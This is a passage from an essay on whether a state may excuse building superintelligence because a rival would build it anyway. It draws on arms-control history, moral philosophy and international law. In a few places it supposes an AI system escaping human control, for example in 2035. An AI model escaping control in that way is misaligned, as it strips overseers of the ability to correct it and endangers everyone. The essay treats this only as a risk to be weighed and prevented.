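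The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw these months as a successful experiment in reducing tension, in which each side answered the other's small concessions. The sequence fits his account, but it doesn't prove that Kennedy's pledge changed Khrushchev's mind. Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators before the speech, and the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev was also quarreling with China, which gave him a reason to improve relations with the West. The pledge may mainly have made it easier for him to defend an agreement he already wanted.

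The treaty also required less of both countries than a full ban would have. Each had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests and could keep developing weapons by testing underground. Each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't end the competition to build better weapons.

### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

The clearest case of reciprocated restraint came as the Soviet Union was falling apart. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships and attack submarines. Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range ones for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells and small missiles. Bush did not wait for a treaty before announcing the cuts, and he asked the Soviet Union to take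 the same steps.

Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts, which Yeltsin confirmed and extended in January 1992. The United States withdrew several thousand weapons. Russia withdrew most of the Soviet tactical stockpile from service. Estimates of that stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000 weapons.

Bush had made his offer a month after hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Bush and his advisers feared that the Soviet government could lose control of thousands of small weapons spread across republics that were about to become independent, and Gorbachev had reason to fear this too. The Americans were giving up little, because the weapons they had kept in Germany to stop an invasion no longer had a purpose. Shells fired from there would have landed in the eastern half of a now united, allied Germany, or in countries that had just left the Soviet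 bloc.

It is hard to say how much the Soviet cuts were a response to the American ones. Soviet commanders had already begun bringing tactical weapons back to Russia from Eastern Europe and some of the republics, and might have continued without an American offer. The independence premise could therefore be partly true here, though in an unusual way, because the rival would have held back whatever the United States did. But Gorbachev replied quickly and closely matched Bush's offer, which suggests that Bush's announcement affected at least the timing and scope of the Soviet cuts.

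No inspections checked whether the promises were kept, and Russia's record is uncertain. American officials later complained that it had not kept all of its commitments, particularly for its ground forces. Russia still has many more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States. Even so, thousands of weapons left service within a few years, probably far faster than a treaty negotiation would have allowed.

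### What went with restraint and what went with cheating

| Case | Could the other side check? | Value of what a state gave up, or would have | Political setting | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Barely | Very high, if the bomb worked | World war | Germany built no bomb |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | Tests, but not research | High | Worsening Cold War | Built, and received no offer |
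| Biological weapons, 1969–1992 | No | Low for the US, higher for Soviet leaders | Détente | Signed the treaty and cheated |
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Large tests, but not all small ones | Rising as new designs waited for tests | Berlin crisis at the end | Stopped, then openly resumed |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Moderate, since underground tests continued | Thaw after the Cuban crisis | Reciprocated |
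| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Very little | Low | Soviet collapse | Mostly reciprocated |

Whether states can observe each other's weapons programs seems to matter most for how an agreement fails. When Khrushchev wanted to resume nuclear testing, he had to do it in public, and the United States could respond within weeks. The Soviet biological program stayed mostly hidden for almost two decades. But in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union matched each other's nuclear cuts with hardly any means of checking, so a rival that has its own reasons to hold back may do so even if it could cheat. Secrecy can also make a rival seem more threatening than it is. During the development of the atomic bomb, Americans who couldn't see what Germany was doing wrongly assumed the worst.

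The weapon's military value, as the rival sees it, is a better guide. American officials considered biological weapons nearly useless and may have expected Soviet officials to agree, but Ovchinnikov had persuaded the Soviet officials otherwise. In 1963 and 1991, by contrast, both governments gave up something they could do without. None of the five cases includes a state that permanently renounced a weapon its leaders considered decisive in return for a rival's promise to do the same.

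Political change helped in 1963 and 1991, when leaders had just had a serious scare and wanted better relations, but it was not enough by itself. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program during détente, while signing several other agreements with the United States. A friendly summit is therefore weak evidence that a rival is keeping a promise nobody can check.

With so few cases, other explanations could fit equally well. The Soviet Union was the main rival in four of the cases, and another government might have behaved differently. The famous cases may also be unusual, because a country that considered a weapon, saw no rival building it and quietly dropped the idea would leave historians much less to write about.

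### How AI differs

The biggest difference between AI and these weapons is that people want to buy AI. Hydrogen bombs had no customers outside governments, and Nixon could close the biological weapons program without upsetting an industry that depended on it. Companies in both the United States and China earn money from frontier AI and would lobby against a halt. That revenue also gives the rival a reason to continue whatever we do, which strengthens the independence premise. On the other hand, giving up so much revenue would be a costly signal.

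AI development is also harder to observe than nuclear testing. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive particles that other countries can collect, whereas a company can train and test a model inside a building. A data center may be visible to satellites, but the images may not show whether it is serving customers or training a more dangerous model. Biological weapons pose a similar problem. The same equipment and staff can do both civilian and forbidden work, which let Biopreparat hide behind a real industry. An AI agreement that relied on promises alone would be open to the same kind of cheating. An agreement closer to the test ban would have to limit an activity that the other side can detect, such as the use of very large numbers of advanced chips, and would require the inspections that Fermi and Rabi hoped to avoid.

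A superintelligence could harm the country that built it, which favors restraint more than any other difference from past weapons. A hydrogen bomb mainly endangers its owner's enemies, so Stalin could want one while fearing the American one. He would have had less reason to want a weapon that might overthrow him. The nearest parallel is 1991, when the Soviet Union's own weapons had become a danger to it, and Gorbachev answered Bush's nuclear cuts with his own in eight days.

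Soviet leaders kept their biological weapons program after an accident in the program killed people in Sverdlovsk. They could blame the deaths on contaminated meat, and the accident did not threaten their hold on power. An AI accident that killed a few dozen people might lead to a similar cover-up. Leaders would have a stronger reason to stop if they thought the next accident could remove them from power.

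## If each state is replaceable, who is responsible?

Suppose that the United States and China will each build superintelligence whatever the other does, and that the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent whether one of them builds it or both do. The substitution, equivalence and independence premises are then all true. An American official can correctly say that stopping the American program would leave the risk at 12 percent, and a Chinese official can say the same about China's. Yet this risk would be zero if neither country had built superintelligence, and nobody else helped create it.

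The evidence on lags, races and past weapons makes it unlikely that all three premises hold for a state at or near the frontier. Even if all three held, a government would still need the responsibility premise, that making no difference removes both responsibility and duty.

### A risk that nobody adds

Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination, because each of two or more causes would have been enough to bring about the outcome alone. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gives the example of two men who shoot him at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed him. If either man had acted differently, Parfit would still have died. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure non identity problem*, describes the general puzzle as one in which a group appears to harm somebody although no individual act does. If making no difference were enough to remove responsibility, neither gunman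 would be responsible for the killing.

The hitman in the earlier example differs slightly from the two gunmen, because he is only a backup who never fires if I shoot the victim first. America and China resemble the two gunmen as long as both are building AI. If a catastrophe came, though, one country's system would probably cause it before the other's could. Suppose an American system escapes control in 2035, a year before a Chinese one would have done so. The Chinese system would then be the backup, and it would be odd for the Americans to deny causing the catastrophe on the grounds that China was about to cause one.

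### Three ways of assigning the risk

Under the but-for test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Applied to risk, this means each state is responsible only for its counterfactual risk, which is the difference between the risk as it is and the risk if that state alone had stopped. Courts start with this test in most injury cases, and it usually works because usually only one person was careless. But if two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal, neither gunman counts as a cause under the test, because the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired.

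Legal theorists developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test partly for such cases. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out the underlying idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright later refined and named it. Even without the second bullet, the first bullet, its path and where the victim was standing were together enough to kill him. Without the first bullet, the other conditions in that set would not have been enough, so the first gunman is a cause of the death. The same reasoning makes the second gunman a cause too.

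In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value as a way for players who cooperate to divide what they gain. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If the risk is 12 percent whether one country builds or both do, America adds 12 percentage points when it joins first and none when it joins second, so its average is 6. China's is also 6, and the two shares add up to the whole risk.

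The three measures are easier to compare if two programs are slightly more dangerous than one. Suppose that either country's program alone creates a 12 percent risk and that both together create a 15 percent risk. Each country's but-for difference is 15 − 12 = 3 percentage points, and its Shapley value is (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5 percentage points. Under the NESS test, both countries are causes of the risk, because either program is enough for a 12 percent risk and the other 3 points require both.

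| Measure | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| NESS | A cause | A cause | No number |
| Shapley | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

The but-for difference is the right number for a government deciding whether to stop alone, because stopping alone would reduce the risk by only 3 points. But it does not fully account for who created the risk. The two differences add up to only 6 of the 15 points, leaving 9 assigned to neither country. A country's difference also depends on what the other country does. If China stopped, America's would rise from 3 points to 12, even though the American program had not changed.

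The NESS test helps identify who took part. It excludes a country whose program could never have produced a dangerous system or hurried anyone else into building one. But it doesn't measure how much each participant contributed, and lawyers designed it for harms that have already happened. If an American system escaped control, China's program would be a cause of that catastrophe only if it had contributed somehow, for instance by making the Americans rush.

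The Shapley value is useful for dividing costs, such as those of safety research or compensation, because the shares always add up to the total. It is a poor guide to what a state should do. In the earlier lesser-evil example, the risk is 10 percent if only we build, 20 percent if only the rival does, and 15 percent if both do. Our Shapley value is positive, at (0.10 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.025, but if we stopped building to eliminate our 2.5-point share, the risk would rise by 5 points.

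Shapley values also shrink as more countries join. If ten countries could each create a 12 percent risk alone, and all ten together created no more than that, each would have a share of 1.2 percentage points. A country could lower its share by helping others start programs, without making anyone safer. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) rejected a simpler way of dividing totals, which he called the "share-of-the-total" view. He held that people should assess an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives.

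The responsibility premise is based only on the but-for difference. That is reasonable for a government choosing whether to stop alone. But "responsible" can also mean that someone should explain what they did, help to put it right or pay for the damage. A but-for difference of zero doesn't show that a state has none of these duties, because by that reasoning the two gunmen would owe nothing to the victim's family.

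### Should only differences guide a choice?

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, can reply that the past matters less than what to do now. If stopping would change nothing, a state that stopped would give something up for no benefit. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example against this reasoning in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the man who would get the job instead would push the research harder.

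According to Williams, utilitarianism implies that George should obviously accept the job, but he thinks many people would doubt that this is the right answer. Utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. For a consequentialist, it makes no difference in itself whether a harm comes about through George's work or someone else's.

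The case combines the replaceability argument with the lesser-evil argument, because the other chemist is more zealous than George. If the two were equally zealous, George's refusal would do nothing to limit the weapons, and his family would still be poor. A state would be in a similar position if stopping would not reduce the risk but would leave its citizens living under a stronger rival.

Jonathan Glover (2003) largely takes the consequentialist side in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He begins with a scientist who excuses work on chemical weapons by saying that someone else would do it, and with the same defense of British arms sales to South Africa. He notes that a hired killer could use the same excuse. He responds by checking whether the act really makes no difference once everything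 is counted.

Refusing often does make a difference. A scientist who turns down a job developing chemical weapons could do something more useful instead. Refusing on principle may also make the work less respectable among colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant for the same job would just complain about the shortage of posts. Someone who takes the job and then campaigns against chemical weapons will look like a hypocrite. The effect of refusing depends on who does it. Glover writes that a refusal by Bertrand Russell could have had a great effect, but that most people attract much less attention. The United States and China are in Russell's position, since every other government would notice if either of them gave up superintelligence. Even if the independence premise is true, it covers only the rival's decision, so American restraint could still influence what Britain, India or the Gulf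 states do later.

Glover pays special attention to spirals, in which each act makes further acts of the same kind more likely. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. An arms race can work the same way, and a state that counts only the immediate effect of its own act will underestimate how much it adds to the risk.

He also rejects treating small harms as zero. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds 100 beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

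The principle applies where harm accumulates gradually. If a hundred model releases together made biological attacks noticeably more likely, each developer would have added to the risk, even if no single release had a detectable effect. The principle doesn't apply to what Glover calls an absolute threshold, such as an election that a candidate wins by a thousand votes, where one more vote changes nothing. The first superintelligence might be such a threshold if it decided the outcome before a second one existed.

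Glover accepts the no-difference argument when the side effects are too small to matter. He adds, partly as a joke, that people who accept it should sometimes not say so in print, because most people who adopted this kind of reasoning would apply it carelessly and in their own favor. Governments, by contrast, use the argument in public, where a rival can hear and repeat it.

Consequentialism also implies what Williams calls negative responsibility, which defenders of national programs rarely mention. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. A government that uses consequentialism to excuse its program is therefore also responsible for any chance it missed to stop both programs. The independence premise doesn't rule out such a chance, because a rival that ignores unilateral restraint could still accept a verified agreement. Stalin,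 for example, might have accepted a ban on hydrogen bomb tests if Truman had offered one.

In the invented example, the risk is 15 percent if both states build, and one state stopping alone would cut it by 3 points. Offering a mutual halt, with a 30 percent chance of success, would cut it by 4.5 points on average (0.3 × 15), and the state would not have to stop first. A consequentialist who accepts that unilateral restraint achieves little should therefore put more effort into an agreement.

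### Wrongs that states do together

Some people respond to the excuse by asking what would happen if everyone acted on it. Glover doesn't think this helps. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the excuse survives this test once the act is fully described. If everyone took such jobs whenever an equally able replacement was waiting, nothing would change. Relying on a less complete description can lead to terrible decisions. A state in a nuclear standoff that ignored how other states would react might conclude that it should disarm, and if it disarmed alone, it might be destroyed.

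In 1984 Parfit argued instead that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) explains that Parfit thought it a mistake to consider only the effects of the particular act, and that he relied mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harm. On this view, the two gunmen both act wrongly because together they kill someone. Likewise, America and China would both act wrongly by building AI, because together they would create a risk that would not otherwise exist.

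It isn't obvious which acts belong in the set. If America, China and Iceland had all held back, there would also have been no risk, but Iceland has no program that could have caused one. The set should therefore include only countries that contribute to the risk, as in the NESS test. Even then, the set's total effect doesn't show how to judge each member. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticized Parfit for presupposing an easy, practical way to get from the effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one.

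Parfit applied the same idea to very large numbers of tiny harms, as when torturers each increase a victim's pain by too little for anyone to notice. The philosopher Jeff McMahan told the New Statesman that this solution was "not uncontentious". The magazine asks whether someone who causes one victim agony does nothing worse than someone who imperceptibly affects a thousand.

By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. In a draft he marked as very rough, he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to" what people together do. He compared choices to positions on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. In an overdetermined case, two people stand in a flat valley. Neither can get higher by moving alone, but they could by moving together. Parfit considered saying that in such cases each person acts rightly and the two together act wrongly. But he thought only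 individuals can deserve blame, so if each is blameless, nobody is to blame.

This later view seems to support the responsibility premise. But Parfit also argues that blame depends on what people had reason to believe when they acted, even if they turn out to be wrong. He imagines ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises. Closing the gate to the miners' shaft would save all ten, and closing the gate to the other shaft would save none. Closing a third gate would save nine in either case. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that closing one of the others would save all ten.

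A government's excuse therefore depends on its evidence. Suppose it says that its rival is certain to build, but the evidence supports only an 80 percent chance. Its program then adds 20 percent of the full risk in expectation, or 2.4 percentage points in the 12 percent example, and it can't escape blame just because the rival eventually builds. Likewise, a government that had good evidence its rival would build may be excused even if the rival never does. American leaders in 1942 had some reason to fear a German atomic bomb, so they were not necessarily wrong to start building one, but they could no longer use this excuse by the end of 1944.

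Fairness might also require a state to hold back even if its restraint made no difference. Glover borrows an example from Lyons in which eight men push a car up a hill when six could manage it. If one of the eight stops pushing, the others have to work harder and can fairly complain. Someone who doesn't vote puts no extra burden on those who do, so Glover sees no unfairness there. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, objects that people who care about fairness think failing to do one's part is bad even when it burdens nobody.

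An agreement to limit AI would resemble the car example more than the election example. If ten countries had agreed to hold back and one kept building, arguing that one program added little risk, the other nine would lose revenue and security to it and would have a fair complaint even by Glover's standard. But this reasoning is weak while no country is holding back, because there is no joint effort to exploit.

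### What career advisers learned

80,000 Hours used replaceability in its practical advice for several years, but gave the idea less weight in 2015, mainly because it is hard to know what happens when someone takes or turns down a job. If they turn it down, the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or its second choice may be much worse than its first. If they take it, the person who would have replaced them does something else, which sets off further changes. 80,000 Hours now advises people either to study their own case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do, or to rely on more dependable considerations, such as whether the organization does valuable work. It adds that a harmful job can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to take similar jobs.

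Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes employers for whom the argument fails completely. Some companies hire every qualified person they can find instead of filling a fixed number of vacancies, so anyone who joins adds to the staff and replaces nobody. In a comment on the post, Benjamin Todd, who wrote a 2012 thesis on the subject, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, roughly estimates that adding one person to an ordinary job market increases the number of jobs filled by 0.2 to 0.8, so replaceability reduces that person's impact but doesn't make it negligible.

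Countries building AI are closer to Kuhn's company, because one country's program doesn't replace another's. Something like Todd's partial replacement could still happen if the United States stopped and freed chips and researchers for other countries.

Todd also says in his comment that 80,000 Hours never told anyone that a harmful career has no net direct impact. According to the 2015 post, though, the organization sometimes suggested early on that direct impact is typically near zero. So even people who had studied the argument closely and had no wish to excuse harm sometimes overstated it, going from "less than it looks" to "almost nothing". Officials defending a program they already want are more tempted to do the same. They can ask a rival what it would do, but they have less reason than a job applicant to trust the answer.

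### How people judge replaceable contributors

Most people think being easy to replace reduces responsibility, but not by much. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested this in *If not me, then who?*, using three experiments with 100 participants each. Half the participants in each experiment read about a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor who build a ship together in a village where other craftspeople could have stepped in if one of the three had been unable to help. The other half read about a machine made of three gears, with spare gears available. Participants rated how responsible each craftsperson or gear was for the success, from 0 to 100.

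Wu and Gerstenberg define replaceability as the chance that at least one substitute would have been available. If each of three substitutes has a 75 percent chance of being available, replaceability is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. They estimated how far ratings fall as replaceability rises from 0 to 100 percent.

| Experiment | What varied | Estimated fall for craftspeople | Estimated fall for gears |
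|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of substitutes (0–3) | 28 points | 42 points |
| 2 | Number (0–4) and availability of substitutes | 13 points | 19 points |
| 3 | Substitutes, and how available the contributor was | 16 points | 24 points |

In the first experiment, the first substitute lowered ratings most, and each further one lowered them less. By the fitted estimates, a craftsperson whom nobody could replace would score about 88, and one who was certain to have a substitute would score about 60. The second experiment showed that people also considered how likely substitutes were to be available. A craftsperson with four colleagues who were probably free got an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 for one whose four colleagues were probably busy. Even someone almost certain to have a substitute was therefore rated far above zero.

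In the first experiment, replaceability best explained the ratings of 32 of the 50 participants who judged craftspeople. A model in which everyone who contributed equally was equally responsible better explained the ratings of the other 18. One of them wrote that the ship needed all three trades, so it didn't matter how many other people were available.

The third experiment, with Stanford undergraduates, tested whether it matters how likely the contributor was to need a substitute. An existing theory predicted more responsibility for a contributor who could easily have been unavailable. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest this might be wrong because it implies that a determined killer is less responsible than one who almost backs out, since it is harder to imagine the determined killer not killing. The results went against the theory, clearly for gears but not clearly for craftspeople. If people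 judge states the same way, they will not hold a government less responsible just because it was always going to build.

These results describe what people think, and people may be wrong. All the outcomes were good, and participants rated causing a success, not deserving blame, which is why it made sense to rate gears. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern. They cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they decided through a market than when they decided alone. In a market, traders can tell themselves that someone else would make the deal. If that explains the result, the excuse makes people more willing to cause harm, as well as reducing their guilt afterwards.

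The substitutes in the ship experiments were also only backups, whereas China is already building. A measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which Wu and Gerstenberg discuss, better fits two active programs. It gives a party less responsibility the more other things would have to change before that party's choice became decisive. If a committee of eleven passes a policy by 6 votes to 5, each supporter is decisive and gets the full score of one. If the vote is 10 to 1, four other supporters would have to switch first, so each gets one-fifth. If America and China could each cause a catastrophe alone, only the other country's program would have to change, so each would get one-half.

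### From persons to states

The replaceability argument is weaker for a major power than the examples about individuals suggest. Williams admits that George's story arbitrarily restricts his options. George can take the job or refuse it, but he can't close the laboratory or make a deal with the other chemist. A government can slow its program, offer to stop if its rival does, pay for inspections or share evidence of danger. Williams also warns that such stories leave out how people got into their situation. A state that helped start a race can't treat the rival's program as something it had no part in creating.

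Williams's own objection is weaker for states. George's refusal expresses who he is, and he and his family suffer most of the consequences, whereas a government that refuses to take part in a wrong imposes the consequences on its citizens. Glover makes a similar complaint about people who refuse when others will suffer for it. Jim, the traveler in Williams's second example, can save nineteen villagers by shooting one, and otherwise soldiers will kill all twenty. Glover would admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but not one who refused in order to protect his integrity. A president who gave up a program solely to feel innocent would deserve the same criticism. Citizens may still reasonably object to a program that endangers the world in their name.

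It is also less clear that a state can be to blame at all. Parfit writes that only individuals make decisions, and that people attribute a decision to a group by following certain rules. States have such rules, in the form of constitutions, cabinets and budgets. A new government also inherits its predecessor's debts and treaties, so a state can still have duties after the officials who approved a program have left. America and China have nothing like this as a pair, so it makes more sense to hold each state responsible than to blame "the superpowers" together.

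If only officials could be responsible, the replaceability argument would apply again within the government, because each official could say that a successor would have signed the same order. Wu and Gerstenberg cite research in which people held the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out, possibly because the second person is easier to replace. An engineer who refuses to train a dangerous model will probably be replaced within weeks. A company that refuses may lose its place to a domestic competitor, but a government can stop all of its companies by law, which leaves only foreign programs as substitutes. The American and Chinese governments could remove most of those substitutes too by stopping together.

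## Does the argument excuse a state from treaty duties?

A government can cite its rival either as a reason not to sign a treaty or as an excuse for breaking one it has already joined. International law lets a government refuse a treaty for any reason, but it is much stricter about excuses for breaking a duty the government already has.

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system a country may build, so for now states use the argument mostly as a reason not to sign one, as when American officials reject global governance of AI. But judges have heard versions of it as an excuse in cases about genocide, carbon emissions and coal mines, and their rulings suggest how courts would treat it if states accepted limits on AI.

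### Refusing to sign

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A government may withhold consent because it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway, and no court will order it to sign. Used this way, the replaceability claim is an ordinary political argument, and its strength depends on the evidence for its premises.

The US Senate used a similar argument about climate change. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto negotiations, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The senators expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of rich countries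 as early as 2015. They argued that American cuts would achieve little while China's emissions grew, which resembles the replaceability argument. They also argued that American industry would pay for cuts that its competitors avoided, which is the disadvantage argument.

The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so President Clinton knew the Senate would reject an agreement without Chinese limits. He also had little chance of getting those limits. The United States had already joined the 1992 UN climate convention, which asks rich countries to take the lead, and in 1995 its members had agreed that the next round of talks would put no new commitments on developing countries. Rich countries had caused most of the warming by then, and the average American emitted several times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person.

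The Kyoto Protocol therefore set limits only for developed countries. The American target was an average of 7 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted China and India. China ratified it in 2002, which committed it to little, since the protocol didn't limit Chinese emissions. China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels passed America's around 2006, and by 2015 they were nearly three times their 1997 level.

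The senators were right that China's emissions would soar. Nobody can know whether they would have risen as much if the United States had accepted limits. European countries did accept them, and China didn't follow for years, which suggests that American cuts alone would not have changed much. But the Senate had asked for limits on both sides, and the two governments did not try that until November 2014, when Presidents Obama and Xi announced targets together. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's would stop growing by around 2030. China's main earlier pledge, in 2009, had covered only emissions per unit of economic output. The Paris Agreement, which requires every member to set itself a target, followed in 2015, and both governments joined it on the same day in 2016.

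China had other reasons to act by then, including smog in its cities and cheaper solar panels. Still, the precedent supports refusing one-sided limits much better than it supports refusing all limits. A government that rejects an AI treaty because it doesn't bind China has a reason to propose one that does, and to do it soon, because 17 years passed between the Senate's vote and the joint announcement.

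### Duties that need no signature

A state that refuses a treaty still has duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, found that these rules require every state to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if it has joined none of the climate treaties. A state breaches this duty if it fails to take the measures within its power, not simply because harm occurs. The opinion isn't binding, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects it to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges agreed.

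Two of the ICJ's findings would matter for AI if a similar duty applied there. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies, so it could not avoid responsibility by saying that OpenAI or Moonshot had built the system. A state can also be responsible for a breach that caused no damage, although nobody can claim compensation without showing that the breach caused damage.

No court has decided whether states have such a duty for AI. Supporters could cite an older principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other countries. The ICJ applied it in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Opponents could reply that the duty to protect the environment developed over decades of treaties and practice, whereas states have barely begun to regulate frontier AI.

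### When a state could not have prevented the harm

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued the government in Belgrade, which had close political, military and financial ties to those forces. The ICJ (2007) found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it. Serbia's leaders had more influence over the killers than any other government. They must have known there was a serious risk of genocide, and they did nothing to prevent it.

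The Serbian authorities claimed that they had been powerless. The ICJ doubted this, but also ruled that it would be irrelevant even if proven, because a state must use all the means reasonably available to it, whether or not they would have been enough. The judges explained that such a claim is generally hard to prove, and that several states, each doing its duty, might together prevent a genocide that none of them could prevent alone. If each could be excused by arguing that its own efforts would have failed, none would have to try.

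This ruling directly contradicts the responsibility premise, at least for one kind of duty. But the possibility that Serbia's breach had made no difference did reduce what Serbia owed. The ICJ held that Bosnia could get compensation only if the genocide would, with sufficient certainty, not have happened had Serbia done its duty. The evidence did not show that, so Bosnia received a formal declaration of the breach and no compensation for it.

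The ICJ confined its ruling to the Genocide Convention. It also held that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. Under that rule, a treaty that only told states to prevent an AI catastrophe would be of little use, because no state could breach it until the catastrophe had happened. A treaty that forbade particular steps, such as training runs above a certain size, would work better, because a state would breach it as soon as it took one. Such a ban would also make Serbia's excuse harder to use. Serbia had to influence what other people did, whereas a state that has promised not to build superintelligence only has to control what happens on its own territory.

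### Small shares of a large harm

The environmental foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch government for cutting emissions too slowly. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to reduce them by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It based the duty on the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires governments to protect people's lives and homes from serious dangers they know about. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented.

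The Dutch government had argued that it could not solve climate change alone and that its extra cuts would have no measurable effect on the world's temperature. The judges answered that each country has to do its part, because otherwise any country could avoid its duty by pointing to other countries or to its own small share. They reasoned that holding each country to its share gives the best chance that all of them will act. They also held that "no reduction is negligible", since every cut leaves more of the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before warming passes a given limit.

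The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2007, when it decided that Massachusetts could sue the federal government for not regulating emissions from new cars. It rejected the idea that nobody can challenge a small step in court just because the step is small, in a passage that an Australian court, the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019), later quoted. The majority also addressed the growth of emissions in China and India, writing that American cuts would slow the rise in global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere".

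The Dutch judges drew support from rules on responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. If several states commit the same wrongful act together, an injured state can hold each of them responsible. If they commit separate wrongful acts that contribute to the same damage, as when several countries pollute one river, each is responsible for its own conduct. The ICJ added in its climate opinion that an injured state can bring a claim against one of them alone, and that the existence of other causes does not by itself free a state from paying for the damage.

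Suppose that the United States and China both broke an AI treaty and an American system then escaped control. Under these rules, other countries could hold the United States responsible without suing China, and the United States could not defend its breach by saying that a Chinese system was about to escape too. That argument might still reduce the compensation it owed, as it did in Serbia's case. If the catastrophe were large enough, there might be no court left to hear the claim.

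### Another mine would supply the coal

The closest legal parallel to "a rival will build it" comes from coal mining. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) calls "market substitution" a common defense of fossil fuel projects. The mining company argues that if it doesn't dig up the coal, someone else will.

Gloucester Resources wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales to produce coking coal, which is used to make steel. The project would have caused at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the coal. The company's expert argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The expert said emissions would then be at least as high, and perhaps higher because some countries have weaker rules. The company was combining the replaceability argument with the lesser-evil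 argument.

The court's chief judge, Brian Preston, rejected both. He found it uncertain that a replacement mine would open abroad. India was taxing coal and expanding renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. The company had also offered no evidence about how prices and supplies would respond if Rocky Hill didn't open. Preston cited a 2017 decision in which an American appeals court rejected a federal agency's assumption of "perfect substitution". The agency had assumed that if it refused to lease land to coal miners, buyers would get exactly as much coal from elsewhere. The appeals court called this irrational because a smaller supply of coal raises its price, and people burn less coal at higher prices.

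Preston also thought the logic was flawed, because unacceptable harm from one mine does not become acceptable just because some other mine might do the same. This objection is persuasive when the other mine is hypothetical and uncertain, as he thought it was here. But it doesn't cover the case that defenders of the replaceability argument have in mind, where a replacement is certain to appear.

Another part of the judgment supports the company's case. Preston found little risk that mining would move abroad, partly because existing and approved Australian mines could supply the same kind of coal. For the same reason, he found that steelmakers did not need Rocky Hill. But if those mines dug more coal to fill the gap, refusing Rocky Hill would save few emissions.

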